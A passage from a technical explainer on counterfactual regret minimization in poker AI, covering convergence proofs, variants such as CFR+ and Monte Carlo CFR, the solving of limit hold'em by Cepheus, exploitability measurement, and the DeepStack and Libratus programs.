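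The weight can still be 0 when the opponent avoids an information set. Player 1 bets every card in the second iteration, so player 2 learns nothing about what to do after a check and bets every card again in the third. Gibson (2014) points out in *Regret Minimization in Games and the Development of Champion Multiplayer Computer Poker-Playing* that learning stops at such places. The harm is limited, because if player 2's unused reply to a check were bad, player 1 would build up regret for not checking and start to check. Any remaining gaps are in situations that an opponent would reach only by mistake. Strass (2026) notes in *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation* that there is no known proof that CFR converges to a sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible play even in those situations.

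### Why small regrets at each decision are enough

CFR reduces regret at each information set separately, but a player cares about regret for the whole game: how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that

total regret ≤ Σ max R⁺(I, a),

where the sum runs over the player's information sets and the maximum over the actions at each one.

The proof works backward from the end of the game. At a player's last decision, a different strategy could have gained at most the largest local regret. At an earlier information set, changing only the current action gains at most the local regret, and a different strategy can also gain by changing play at the information sets that follow. The counterfactual weight of each later set equals the earlier set's weight multiplied by the probability that chance and the opponent lead from the earlier set to the later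 one, so the later gains can be added without correcting for the player's own probabilities. Repeating this step back to the start of the game gives the inequality.

Perfect recall ensures that the sum counts no information set twice. A player who remembers whether they bet or checked cannot reach the same information set after both actions, so all the information sets that follow one action are separate from those that follow the other. The player from the first section who chooses left or right and then forgets the choice lacks perfect recall, so the same second decision follows both actions.

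After two iterations of Kuhn poker, the sum for player 1 is 21/24 and the true total regret is 17/24. The sum is too high because it includes gains that no single strategy could collect together. With a Queen, for instance, it includes 3/24 for betting and 2/24 for calling a bet after checking, but a player who bets the Queen never gets to call.

In Gibson's exact version, the regret toward any particular strategy is the sum of the local regrets for its actions, each multiplied by the probability that the strategy chooses that action and by the strategy's own reach probability. Own reach therefore belongs in the calculation, but it is calculated from the alternative strategy, not from how the player has been playing.

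Combining the inequality with the bound for regret matching gives

average regret ≤ Δ × |Iᵢ| × √|A| / √T,

where |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets, |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them, and Δ is the difference between the best and worst results of the game. Reducing the bound by half takes four times as many iterations. In Kuhn poker, it comes to 4 × 6 × √2/√T, or about 34/√T, so guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 chips would take 11.5 million iterations.

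Zinkevich and colleagues also derive a better bound for poker. The chance weights of a player's possible cards add up to 1 at each point in the betting, so all the cards together count as one information set. Player 1 in Kuhn poker has only two such points, at the start and after a check and a bet. That reduces the bound to about 11/√T and the guarantee to 1.3 million iterations. Under this bound, distinguishing more hands does not increase the number of iterations needed, although each iteration takes longer.

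### Why the average strategy is the answer

In the first four iterations, Player 1 bluffed with a Jack at rates of 1/2, 1, 3/8 and 0, and none of the four strategies as a whole was close to equilibrium. Neller and Lanctot write that the most common misunderstanding about CFR is to expect the final strategy to converge. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the strategies from all iterations.

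Suppose player 1's average regret is ε₁ and player 2's is ε₂, and let A be player 1's average winnings over all iterations. No fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than A + ε₁ on average against the strategies player 2 used, so none earns more than that against the average of those strategies. By the same argument, no strategy for player 2 can hold the winnings of player 1's average strategy below A − ε₂. If both players use their average strategies, their combined gain from switching to best responses is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂. As both regrets shrink toward zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

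The individual strategies may keep cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favors rock, the opponent builds up regret for not playing paper and shifts toward it. The first player then builds up regret for not playing scissors, and so on. Each player can repeat this cycle indefinitely while playing each move a third of the time on average.

In a game with several decisions, the average has to behave like a player who picks one iteration at random and follows its strategy for the whole game. CFR therefore does weight the average by the player's own reach probability:

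average σ(I, a) = Σ πᵢᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σ πᵢᵗ(I),

where both sums run over the iterations t. The first three iterations of Kuhn poker show the difference this makes when player 1 has a Queen:

| Iteration | Checks the Queen | Would then call a bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | never | always |
| 3 | 1/4 | always |

If a player picks one of these strategies at random and then checks, the player cannot be using the second, and is twice as likely to be using the first as the third. The probability of calling is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, which matches the formula. The plain average of the last column is 5/6 because it gives all three strategies equal weight.

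### Three or more players

The argument for averages depends on there being two players, with A being one player's gain and the other's loss. With more players, CFR still makes each player's average regret go to zero, but this guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This means that if a mediator picked one iteration at random and told each player to use their strategy from it, no player could expect to earn more by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator and use some fixed strategy.

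Even bad strategies can satisfy this condition. In one of Gibson's examples, the first player chooses A, B or C, which earn 1, 0 and −1 if the second player chooses a, and 0, 2 and 1 if the second player chooses b. The second player always gets zero. A mediator recommends the pair (A, a) half the time, and (B, b) and (C, b) a quarter of the time each. The first player averages 5/4 by following the recommendations and could get at most 1 by always making the same choice, so the condition holds even though C always earns one point less than B.

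A Nash equilibrium would also give a player less protection in a three-player game. Gibson describes a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins 2 and the others lose 1 each, while three identical choices earn everybody 0. The players are in equilibrium when player 1 chooses heads and the others choose tails. If player 2 switches to heads, player 2 still loses 1, but player 1 goes from winning 2 to losing 1.

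CFR often does well in such games anyway. Gibson proves that, under certain conditions, it stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative, such as calling a bet with a Jack in Kuhn poker. It then also stops using actions that become worse once those are gone, such as betting a Queen as player 1. In three-player hold'em, Gibson found that the latest strategy performed as well as the average. Dropping the average halved the memory needed, and Gibson's programs won six of the seven three-player events they entered in the Annual Computer Poker Competition between 2010 and 2013.

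### From three cards to hold'em

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player *limit* Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. The full game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, far too many for the computers of 2007, so they sorted the cards into ten groups in each of the four betting rounds, by how likely and how variable a win was, and played every hand in a group the same way. The simplified game had 57 million information sets and 1.65 × 10¹² states, about a hundred times as many as any version researchers had solved before.

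They ran two billion iterations, which took four processors less than fourteen days. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy could lose at most 2.2 millibets per hand to a best response. A *millibet* is a thousandth of the bet size in the first two rounds, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. This limit doesn't apply to real hold'em, where an opponent could win more by using differences between cards that the groups ignored. But in matches of the full game, the programs with more groups consistently beat those with fewer, and they also beat two strong earlier programs.

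### Looking at part of the game at a time

Zinkevich and colleagues could not have made two billion complete passes through 1.65 × 10¹² states, so they used *chance sampling*. In each iteration, they dealt one random sequence of card groups to the players and updated only the 6,378 information sets that were possible with those cards. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet the strategy was already exploitable by less than 13 millibets per hand. They showed that sampling increases the number of iterations needed roughly in proportion to the number of card groups in the last round, but reduces the work per iteration by a factor of nearly the square of that number.

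Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended this idea in 2009 to *Monte Carlo CFR*, which can sample the players' actions too. To keep the estimates right on average, it divides each result by the probability of having sampled it. Gibson describes two common versions:

- *External sampling* picks one random action for chance and for the opponent, but tries all of the learner's own actions. The probability of visiting a history then equals its counterfactual reach probability, so the weight and the division cancel, and the program can add up plain regrets.
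- *Outcome sampling* follows a single path through the game. It must sometimes sample actions that the learner's strategy would avoid, because it would otherwise never find out what they earn.

Each iteration becomes cheaper and less accurate. Gibson reports that both versions reached equilibrium faster than full passes in several games.

### Forgetting old regrets

In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, player 1 learned to bet Jacks against an opponent who folded Kings. The opponent stopped folding Kings immediately afterward, but the regrets from that iteration remained in the totals. Several later versions of CFR give old regrets less weight.

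CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, raises every negative total to zero after each iteration. In the Kuhn example, the total for checking a Jack would be raised from −1/8 to 0 after the first iteration and would reach 1/3 after the second, so player 1 would bluff with 3/11 of Jacks in the third iteration instead of 3/8. CFR+ helps more when an action that used to be bad becomes good. Player 2's total for folding a Queen would never fall to −23/48, so player 2 could start folding as soon as folding was better.

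CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average. Strass explains that iteration t counts t times as much as the first. Researchers later used CFR+ to solve limit hold'em.

Its advantage is mostly empirical. According to *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025), neither regret matching nor the version used in CFR+ is guaranteed to converge faster than 1/√T in zero-sum games, although the CFR+ version typically does much better in practice. The same paper shows that in some two-player games where the players' interests are aligned, negative totals stall ordinary regret matching for exponentially long periods, until the total of the only good action becomes positive again.

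Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's *Discounted CFR* (2019) shrinks totals gradually. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives the usual settings. After iteration t, the program multiplies positive totals by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) and negative totals by 1/2, and it gives iteration t a weight of t² in the average. A positive total loses half its value after the first iteration but only about 3% after the tenth.

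*Predictive CFR* adds a prediction of the next iteration's regrets to the totals when choosing a strategy, then removes it. The prediction is usually that the regrets will be the same as in the last iteration. After two iterations of Kuhn poker, the total regrets for a Jack are 3/24 for betting and 5/24 for checking, which give a bluffing rate of 3/8 in the third iteration. Adding a prediction of another 8/24 for checking would reduce that rate to 3/16.

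Kim and Sandholm consider predictive CFR+ the best performer in most applications, but poker seems to be an exception. In *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026), Li and Huang compared twelve update rules. On Kuhn poker, a predictive version came 14 times closer to equilibrium than their standard version of CFR+. On Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with six cards and two betting rounds, the standard version did best, and the comparable predictive methods were 19 to 70 times further from equilibrium.

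### Taking turns to learn

In the worked example, both players updated simultaneously, so player 2's first update responded to player 1's old strategy. Most modern versions alternate the updates, so player 2 responds to player 1's new strategy. Li and Huang found that after 10,000 iterations, alternating left the average strategies 119 times closer to equilibrium on Kuhn poker and 321 times closer on Leduc. The benefit was smaller in three versions of liar's dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice, where it fell from 8 times to 3 times as the game got larger.

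A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. Li and Huang tested this by giving player 2 the same new information as a prediction that the program discarded after each iteration. On Kuhn poker, the result was 75 times further from equilibrium than with true alternation. Evidently, some but not all of the new information has to enter the running totals. In 47 small games without sequential moves, adding half of it to the totals brought the typical result within a factor of two of full alternation.

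They also show that the distance from equilibrium under alternation equals the two players' regrets minus a third term, the amount player 1 gains from each update before player 2 responds. This term is never negative. In the 47 games, it accounted for roughly 40% of the speedup, and lower regrets accounted for the rest. No one yet knows why alternation lowers the regrets.

### Making the latest strategy converge

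Storing an average strategy takes a second table as large as the table of regrets, so researchers would like the latest strategy to converge without averaging. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) shows that the usual methods can fail to converge this way. In one small game, three versions of the CFR+ update, including the alternating one, were still about 0.1 from equilibrium after 100,000 iterations. The paper proves that the basic version converges if each player's equilibrium strategy is the only best response to the other's, but this condition excludes any equilibrium in which players randomise, as they must in Kuhn poker. Two modified versions converge without the condition.

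*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives a version of CFR whose total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, so its average regret after T iterations shrinks as 1/T. It also proves that at least one of the first T strategies, though not necessarily the last, is within a distance of order 1/√T of equilibrium. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) makes the last strategy converge by adjusting the payoffs during learning. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) aims for a stricter equilibrium, in which players are also prepared for small mistakes by their opponents. This addresses the situations that ordinary CFR may leave unlearned.

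Two papers from late 2026, *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* and *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, show that forms of regret matching converge *linearly*, meaning that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. This is much faster than 1/T. Li and Huang note that one such result requires a technical condition on the size of the regret totals.

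Other recent work makes each iteration faster. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as operations on large, mostly empty matrices, so that a graphics processor can update all the decisions at the same depth of the game at once. On a version of the board game Battleship with 52 million states, their program ran about 4,100 times faster than the C++ version in Google DeepMind's game library, OpenSpiel, ran on an ordinary processor. On Kuhn poker, which has only 58 states, it was 360 times slower, because starting each operation on the graphics processor took longer than the arithmetic.

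## Solving limit hold'em and measuring what can still be exploited

Early programs for limit hold'em used CFR to solve a simplified game in which similar hands shared one strategy. In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced a nearly unbeatable strategy for the full two-player game, computed without grouping similar hands, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. They called the program Cepheus. Gibson, in the same research group at the University of Alberta, had described the game as too large to solve as recently as spring 2014.

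They count 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets in the game. Many of the information sets differ only by a swap of suits, and merging those leaves 1.38 × 10¹³. The largest simplified version anyone had solved before was about 360 times smaller.

Memory was the first obstacle, because the regret totals and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and arranged them to compress well, which shrank the regrets to about a thirteenth of their size. They used CFR+ and found that its latest strategy kept getting closer to equilibrium without averaging. They also computed an average, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The remaining data took 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

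Heads-up limit hold'em was split into 110,565 subgames, which were spread over 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. An iteration took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

That figure is an average over the two seats. Cepheus's strategy as dealer wins at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, and its strategy in the other seat limits any dealer to at most 89.7, so the value of the game to the dealer must lie between the two. Players swap seats after every game, so the exploitability is half the gap, or about 1 mbb/g. The dealer's advantage is consistent with Kuhn's remark about the disadvantage of acting first, since the dealer acts last in three of the four betting rounds.

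### Why a small loss counts as a solution

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is *weakly solved* when somebody has a strategy that secures its value from the start, and *strongly solved* when they have one for every position. Strong solutions make no sense in poker, because a position partway through a hand has no single value, as Coin Toss showed.

"Essentially" refers to the remaining 0.986 mbb/g. Luck makes so small a loss very hard to detect, because the result of one game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Imagine an opponent who plays a perfect best response to Cepheus for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is

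200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 games,

and the standard deviation of the average result is 5/√61,320,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/g. Results fall more than 1.64 standard deviations below their expected value one time in twenty. An opponent with a true advantage of 1.64 × 0.64 = 1.05 mbb/g would therefore still have a one in twenty chance of ending this lifetime of poker without a profit. Bowling and colleagues rounded this to a threshold of 1 mbb/g, and Cepheus is just under it.

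The same formula gives the number of games that the perfect opponent would need for an expected profit of 1.64 standard deviations:

(1.64 × 5 / 0.000986)² ≈ 69 million,

or 79 years at that pace. Against the group's 2011 competition program, which was exploitable for 106 mbb/g, about 6,000 games would do. That is 30 hours of play.

### Computing a best response for every hand at once

Checking Cepheus by visiting every state of the game would have taken ten years, even at three billion states per second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) had already reduced the job to about a day.

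Their method traverses the *public tree*, which contains only the bets and shared cards that a spectator would see. At each point it keeps a list of the probabilities that the opponent would have played this way with each private hand. The opponent cannot see the best responder's cards, so the same list applies to every hand the best responder could hold. The conventional method looks up these probabilities separately for each of those hands, up to 1,326 times.

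Kuhn poker is small enough to show a step. Suppose player 1 bets every Jack and every King but no Queens. After a bet, the list for Jack, Queen and King is 1, 0, 1. Player 2 loses 1 by folding and wins or loses 2 by calling, and cannot face their own card:

| Player 2's card | Weaker cards that bet | Stronger cards that bet | Fold | Call | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
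| Queen | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| King | 1 | 0 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

These are totals over the opponent's possible cards. Each deal has probability 1/6, so this part of the game is worth (−1 + 0 + 2)/6 = 1/6 of a chip to player 2. The method passes the whole last column back up the tree. At the best responder's decisions, it keeps the larger value for each card. At the opponent's decisions and at deals, it adds the values from the branches.

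In hold'em, each player could have any of 1,081 hands once all five shared cards are on the table, and comparing every pair would take more than a million steps. Johanson and colleagues instead sort the hands by strength. Moving up the list, they keep running totals of the probability of weaker and stronger opposing hands, as in the second and third columns above. They then subtract the opposing hands that contain either of the player's own cards, and add back the one hand that contains both, which they subtracted twice. This makes the comparison 7.7 times faster, and merging equivalent suits makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work would take one processor 76 days, but it divides into 24,570 independent pieces, so 72 processors can finish it in just over a day.

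### Good results and large weaknesses

Johanson and colleagues measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found exploitabilities from 135 to 422 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750, giving up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Strong professionals aim to win about 50. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in one event, was exploitable for 300 mbb/g. One of the University of Alberta's programs was exploitable for less than half as much but lost to Rockhopper by about 3 mbb/g.

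Cepheus later provided a second test, because the older programs could play against a nearly perfect opponent that made no attempt to exploit them. The extended 2017 version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* gives both results for the University of Alberta's programs, in mbb/g:

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
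| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, even though a best response could have beaten its strategy by 235 mbb/g. The professionals could not study the strategy itself, and its weaknesses would have been hard to find from the results of play.

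Most of the exploitability came from the *abstraction*, the simplified game that the programs solved. Inside its abstraction, the 2007 strategy of Zinkevich and colleagues could lose at most 2.2 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game). In real hold'em, Hyperborean 2007 lost more than a hundred times that amount to a best response.

Hyperborean 2009 shows the risk of solving a game in parts. Its designers wanted a more detailed abstraction than they could solve all at once, so they solved fragments of it separately and joined the results. The program lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, but its exploitability rose to 441 mbb/g.

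### Why more detail can make a strategy worse

Competitors assumed that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that this can fail even when the solver finds an exact equilibrium. In their smallest example, player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column at the same time, and the table gives player 1's winnings:

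| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If player 1 chooses B with probability p, the four columns pay 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. The best guarantee is 5.33, at p = 8/9, where c and d pay the same. Now let player 1 solve smaller games that leave out some of player 2's columns:

| Columns included | Player 1's p | Guarantee in the smaller game | Worst case in the full game |
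|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 8/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Adding column c makes the smaller game more like the real one but makes player 1's strategy worse. B has a lower payoff against c, so player 1 shifts toward A. Column d makes that shift a mistake in the real game, but the smaller game still lacks that column.

Giving player 1 more options can do similar harm. If player 1 has only B and player 2 has only c, player 1 plays B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If player 1 also has A, A looks better because it earns 8 against c, but it can earn as little as 0 in the full game.

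In Leduc poker, the first player's strategy also became more exploitable when both players could tell more cards apart. It was exploitable for 272 thousandths of a bet per hand when both treated Jacks and Queens as the same private card, and for 360 thousandths when both could distinguish all three ranks.

Waugh and colleagues proved that extra detail on a player's own side never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent's side has no abstraction, because the player is then preparing for everything a real opponent could do. CFR-BR, in the earlier table, looks for the least exploitable strategy in real hold'em that its card groups allow. With the same groups as Hyperborean 2011, it reduced exploitability from 106 to 37 mbb/g. So about two thirds of Hyperborean's exploitability came from solving for an equilibrium against an opponent who also used the groups, not from the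 groups themselves.

These failures seem to be less common in hold'em than in Leduc. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping cards, and in every case larger abstractions produced less exploitable strategies. They did find a form of overfitting. As CFR ran longer, exploitability kept falling within the abstraction, but in the real game it fell quickly and then began to rise slowly. Solving a game with slightly wrong payoffs could even reduce exploitability in the real game. One of Polaris's strategies, computed for a game that paid winners 7% extra, was exploitable for 227 mbb/g in the real game, compared with 235 for the version with the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may hide some of the abstraction's errors, but they leave the question open.

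### How Cepheus plays

Players had long argued about whether the dealer should ever *limp*, which means calling instead of raising on the first action. Cepheus limps 0.06% of the time, and never more than 0.5% of the time with any particular hand. Conventional wisdom was right to favor raising, which gives the opponent a chance to fold immediately.

When dealing, Cepheus almost never makes the last permitted raise of the first round, though some strong human players do so with many different hands. Even with a pair of aces, the best starting hand, Cepheus makes that raise less than 0.01% of the time. This resembles the Kuhn equilibrium in which player 1 checks every King. A dealer who calls with aces as well as weaker hands reveals little about their hand by calling.

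Cepheus also plays more weak hands than most people do. As the non-dealer, it folds fewer hands when the dealer raises and is much more likely to raise again with a low pair such as threes or fours. Bowling and colleagues caution that other equilibria may involve different play, as they do in Kuhn poker.

Over two years, visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million games against Cepheus, which won 170 mbb/g on average. Many visitors quit within a hundred games, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at the 821 who had played at least 500. To avoid rewarding luck, they ranked these players on half of their games and measured their results on the other half. The lowest fifth lost 225 mbb/g. The highest fifth lost 87, which was still more than any program in the table lost to Cepheus.

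### A cheaper test for no-limit hold'em

In *no-limit* hold'em, players may bet any number of their remaining chips. The version used in computer poker competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so an exact best response is infeasible to compute. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response* (LBR), a program that plays against the strategy under test with access to that strategy's probabilities. Because LBR follows the rules of poker, its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

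LBR uses Bayes' theorem to keep track of the opponent's range after each action. It then chooses its own action on the assumption that nobody will bet again, except that the opponent may fold to the bet that LBR is considering. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and LBR would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 4. If LBR bets 10, the opponent's strategy folds 60% of its range, and LBR beats only 20% of the hands that call. Betting is worth

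0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4,

so LBR bets.

LBR looks only one action ahead, so it tends to bet too early. The best reply to a player who always calls is to wait for all the shared cards and then bet all the chips with the better half of hands. That bet wins three quarters of the time and loses one quarter, so with 200 big blinds each, the strategy earns 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per game. LBR won only 34, because it bet all its chips as soon as it was ahead. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

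They tested four competition programs, with these results in mbb/g:

| Program | LBR only folds or calls | LBR chooses from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

All four programs lost more than four times as much to LBR as they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of them lost about as much as they would have by folding, or more, to an opponent that never bet. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where every match between the top three programs was decided by less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, although LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

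The card groups caused most of the losses. LBR won almost as much from the two Hyperborean programs when it used only bet sizes in their abstractions. Lisý and Bowling therefore tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of a player's chips. When limited to those bets, LBR lost 536 mbb/g to the program, even though a true best response with the same limits would have won 90 mbb/g. So a poor result for LBR is no evidence that a strategy is safe. With 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g from the same program, which had to treat every other bet size as one of its two.

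Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) later generalised LBR into the trained attacker described in the first section. This attacker uses search and reinforcement learning instead of assuming that betting stops, so it also works outside poker.

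## Searching during a hand of no-limit hold'em

The four no-limit programs that lost heavily to LBR all used strategies that their designers had computed in advance for a simplified game. Nobody can compute a strategy for all of no-limit hold'em, as Bowling and colleagues did for limit. In the competition version, each player starts a hand with $20,000 and can bet almost any whole number of dollars. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm put the number of decision points at about 10¹⁶¹ and note that a computer could not go through the whole game even once.

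A strategy computed in advance therefore has to leave out most bet sizes, and opponents can look for the ones it handles worst. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in a small poker game with three bet sizes, one of which the precomputed strategy left out. A program that rounded the missing bet to a nearby size was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g, compared with 119 mbb/g when it calculated a new response during play.

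### DeepStack: re-solving at every decision

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program that never has a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it calculates a strategy for the next part of the hand, uses it for one action and throws it away. They call this *continual re-solving*. DeepStack carries only two lists from one decision to the next:

- its own range
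- a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, which estimates what the opponent can earn by reaching this point with that hand.

The values in the second list serve as opt-out payoffs, which prevent the opponent from gaining by entering the subgame with different hands, as in Coin Toss. DeepStack updates the lists as follows:

1. After its own action, it updates its range with Bayes' theorem and replaces the opponent's values with the ones it has just calculated for that action.
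2. After a new shared card, it removes the hands that have become impossible from its range and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
3. After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

It may seem strange to ignore the opponent's action, but Kuhn poker shows why this works. Suppose a program plays as player 1, uses the equilibrium with a = 1/6, and has just checked. It checks 5/6 of its Jacks, all its Queens and half its Kings, so its two lists are:

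| Card | Program's range | Player 2's value with this card |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 5/14 | −1 |
| Queen | 6/14 | +1/4 |
| King | 3/14 | +14/11 |

Player 2 now bets. The program has thrown away its plan to call with half its Queens and has to work out a new one. It should fold every Jack and call with every King, so let c be the probability that it calls with a Queen. If player 2 has a Jack, the program has a Queen two thirds of the time and a King otherwise, so player 2's bluff earns

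2/3 × (1 − 3c) − 1/3 × 2 = −2c.

If player 2 has a King, the program has a Jack with probability 5/11 and a Queen with probability 6/11, so the bet earns

5/11 × 1 + 6/11 × (1 + c) = 1 + 6c/11.

The Jack's value stays at or below −1 only if c is at least 1/2, and the King's stays at or below 14/11 only if c is at most 1/2. The program therefore finds the equilibrium frequency of 1/2 again, without estimating how often player 2 bets each card.

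The same approach handles unusual bet sizes. DeepStack starts each calculation from the actual pot, so it never has to round the opponent's bet.

### A strategy for every hand the program might hold

The program in this example has one card but calculates what to do with each of the three it could have. DeepStack does the same in hold'em. It calculates the probability of taking each action with every pair of cards it could have, then picks an action at random using the probabilities for the pair it does have.

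A program that searched only for the best action with its actual cards might make large bets with strong hands and check weak ones. An opponent who understood the program could then work out its hand from its bets. Planning for every hand it could hold lets the program balance its bluffs against its bets with strong hands. An opponent who knows the exact strategy can still learn something from a bet, but only as much as the program allowed for when choosing its probabilities. Libratus, ReBeL, Student of Games and Pluribus, the other programs in this section, also plan for hands they do not hold.

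### Estimating values where the search stops

Re-solving to the end of the hand takes too long in the early betting rounds, so DeepStack searches only to the end of the current round. A neural network takes the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges at that point, and estimates a counterfactual value for every hand each player could hold. DeepStack searches with CFR, which changes the ranges with each iteration, so it has to run the network again each time.

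Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks from later rounds to earlier ones. They first used CFR to solve ten million random situations with four shared cards on the table, which took 175 core-years, and trained one network on the results. They then used that network to solve a million situations with three shared cards and trained a second network on those solutions. They made the ranges random because CFR passes through many unlikely ranges before it settles on a solution.

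DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting all its chips. This reduces each search to about ten million decision points, which it can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues prove that without this restriction its exploitability would be less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the network's values, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee doesn't cover the restricted list of bets that DeepStack uses in practice.

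### The match against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack in November and December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 games, and the top three finishers won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven players completed all their games. Over 44,852 games, DeepStack won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game, with a 95% margin of error of 220.

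To reduce the effect of luck, Moravčík and colleagues used a method called AIVAT. Each time a card appears, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the new situation with the average over all the cards that could have appeared, and subtracts the difference from the result. It makes a similar correction for DeepStack's random choices. These corrections average out to zero, so they favor neither side. With them, the margin of error fell to 40 mbb/g, and DeepStack's estimated advantage was 486 mbb/g.

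The correction made a large difference for individual players. Martin Sturc, who finished first, won 515 mbb/g from DeepStack in actual chips, but AIVAT estimated that he would have lost 70 with average luck. He was the only one of the eleven players whose adjusted loss was not statistically significant.

These results show that DeepStack was much stronger than the players it faced, but not that it could beat the best players. Brown and Sandholm point out that the professionals did not specialize in two-player no-limit poker, and that DeepStack's designers never showed it beating the leading earlier programs. LBR lost at least 383 mbb/g to DeepStack in every setting tested, but LBR had also lost to an exploitable program when it could use only two bet sizes.

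### Libratus: a blueprint with repairs

Brown and Sandholm developed Libratus independently at about the same time. They computed its blueprint, a strategy for the whole game, by running Monte Carlo CFR on a simplified version. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds, but in the fourth it sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

Libratus normally plays the first two rounds from the blueprint. In the third, it begins solving the rest of the hand without grouping any cards. If the opponent makes a bet that the solution doesn't cover, Libratus adds that bet and solves again. For each opposing hand, the opt-out payoff is then what the opponent could have earned from the best action the solution already covered, so an unusual bet size should bring no advantage. Libratus repeats this for every such bet, a method Brown and Sandholm call *nested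 subgame solving*.

When Libratus first reaches the third round, it uses unsafe solving, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm chose this because it often works well and requires less computation in advance. Libratus uses the safe method for every later solution in the hand.

Solving during play accounted for most of Libratus's strength. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 8 ± 15 mbb/g (95% margin of error). The full program beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/g.

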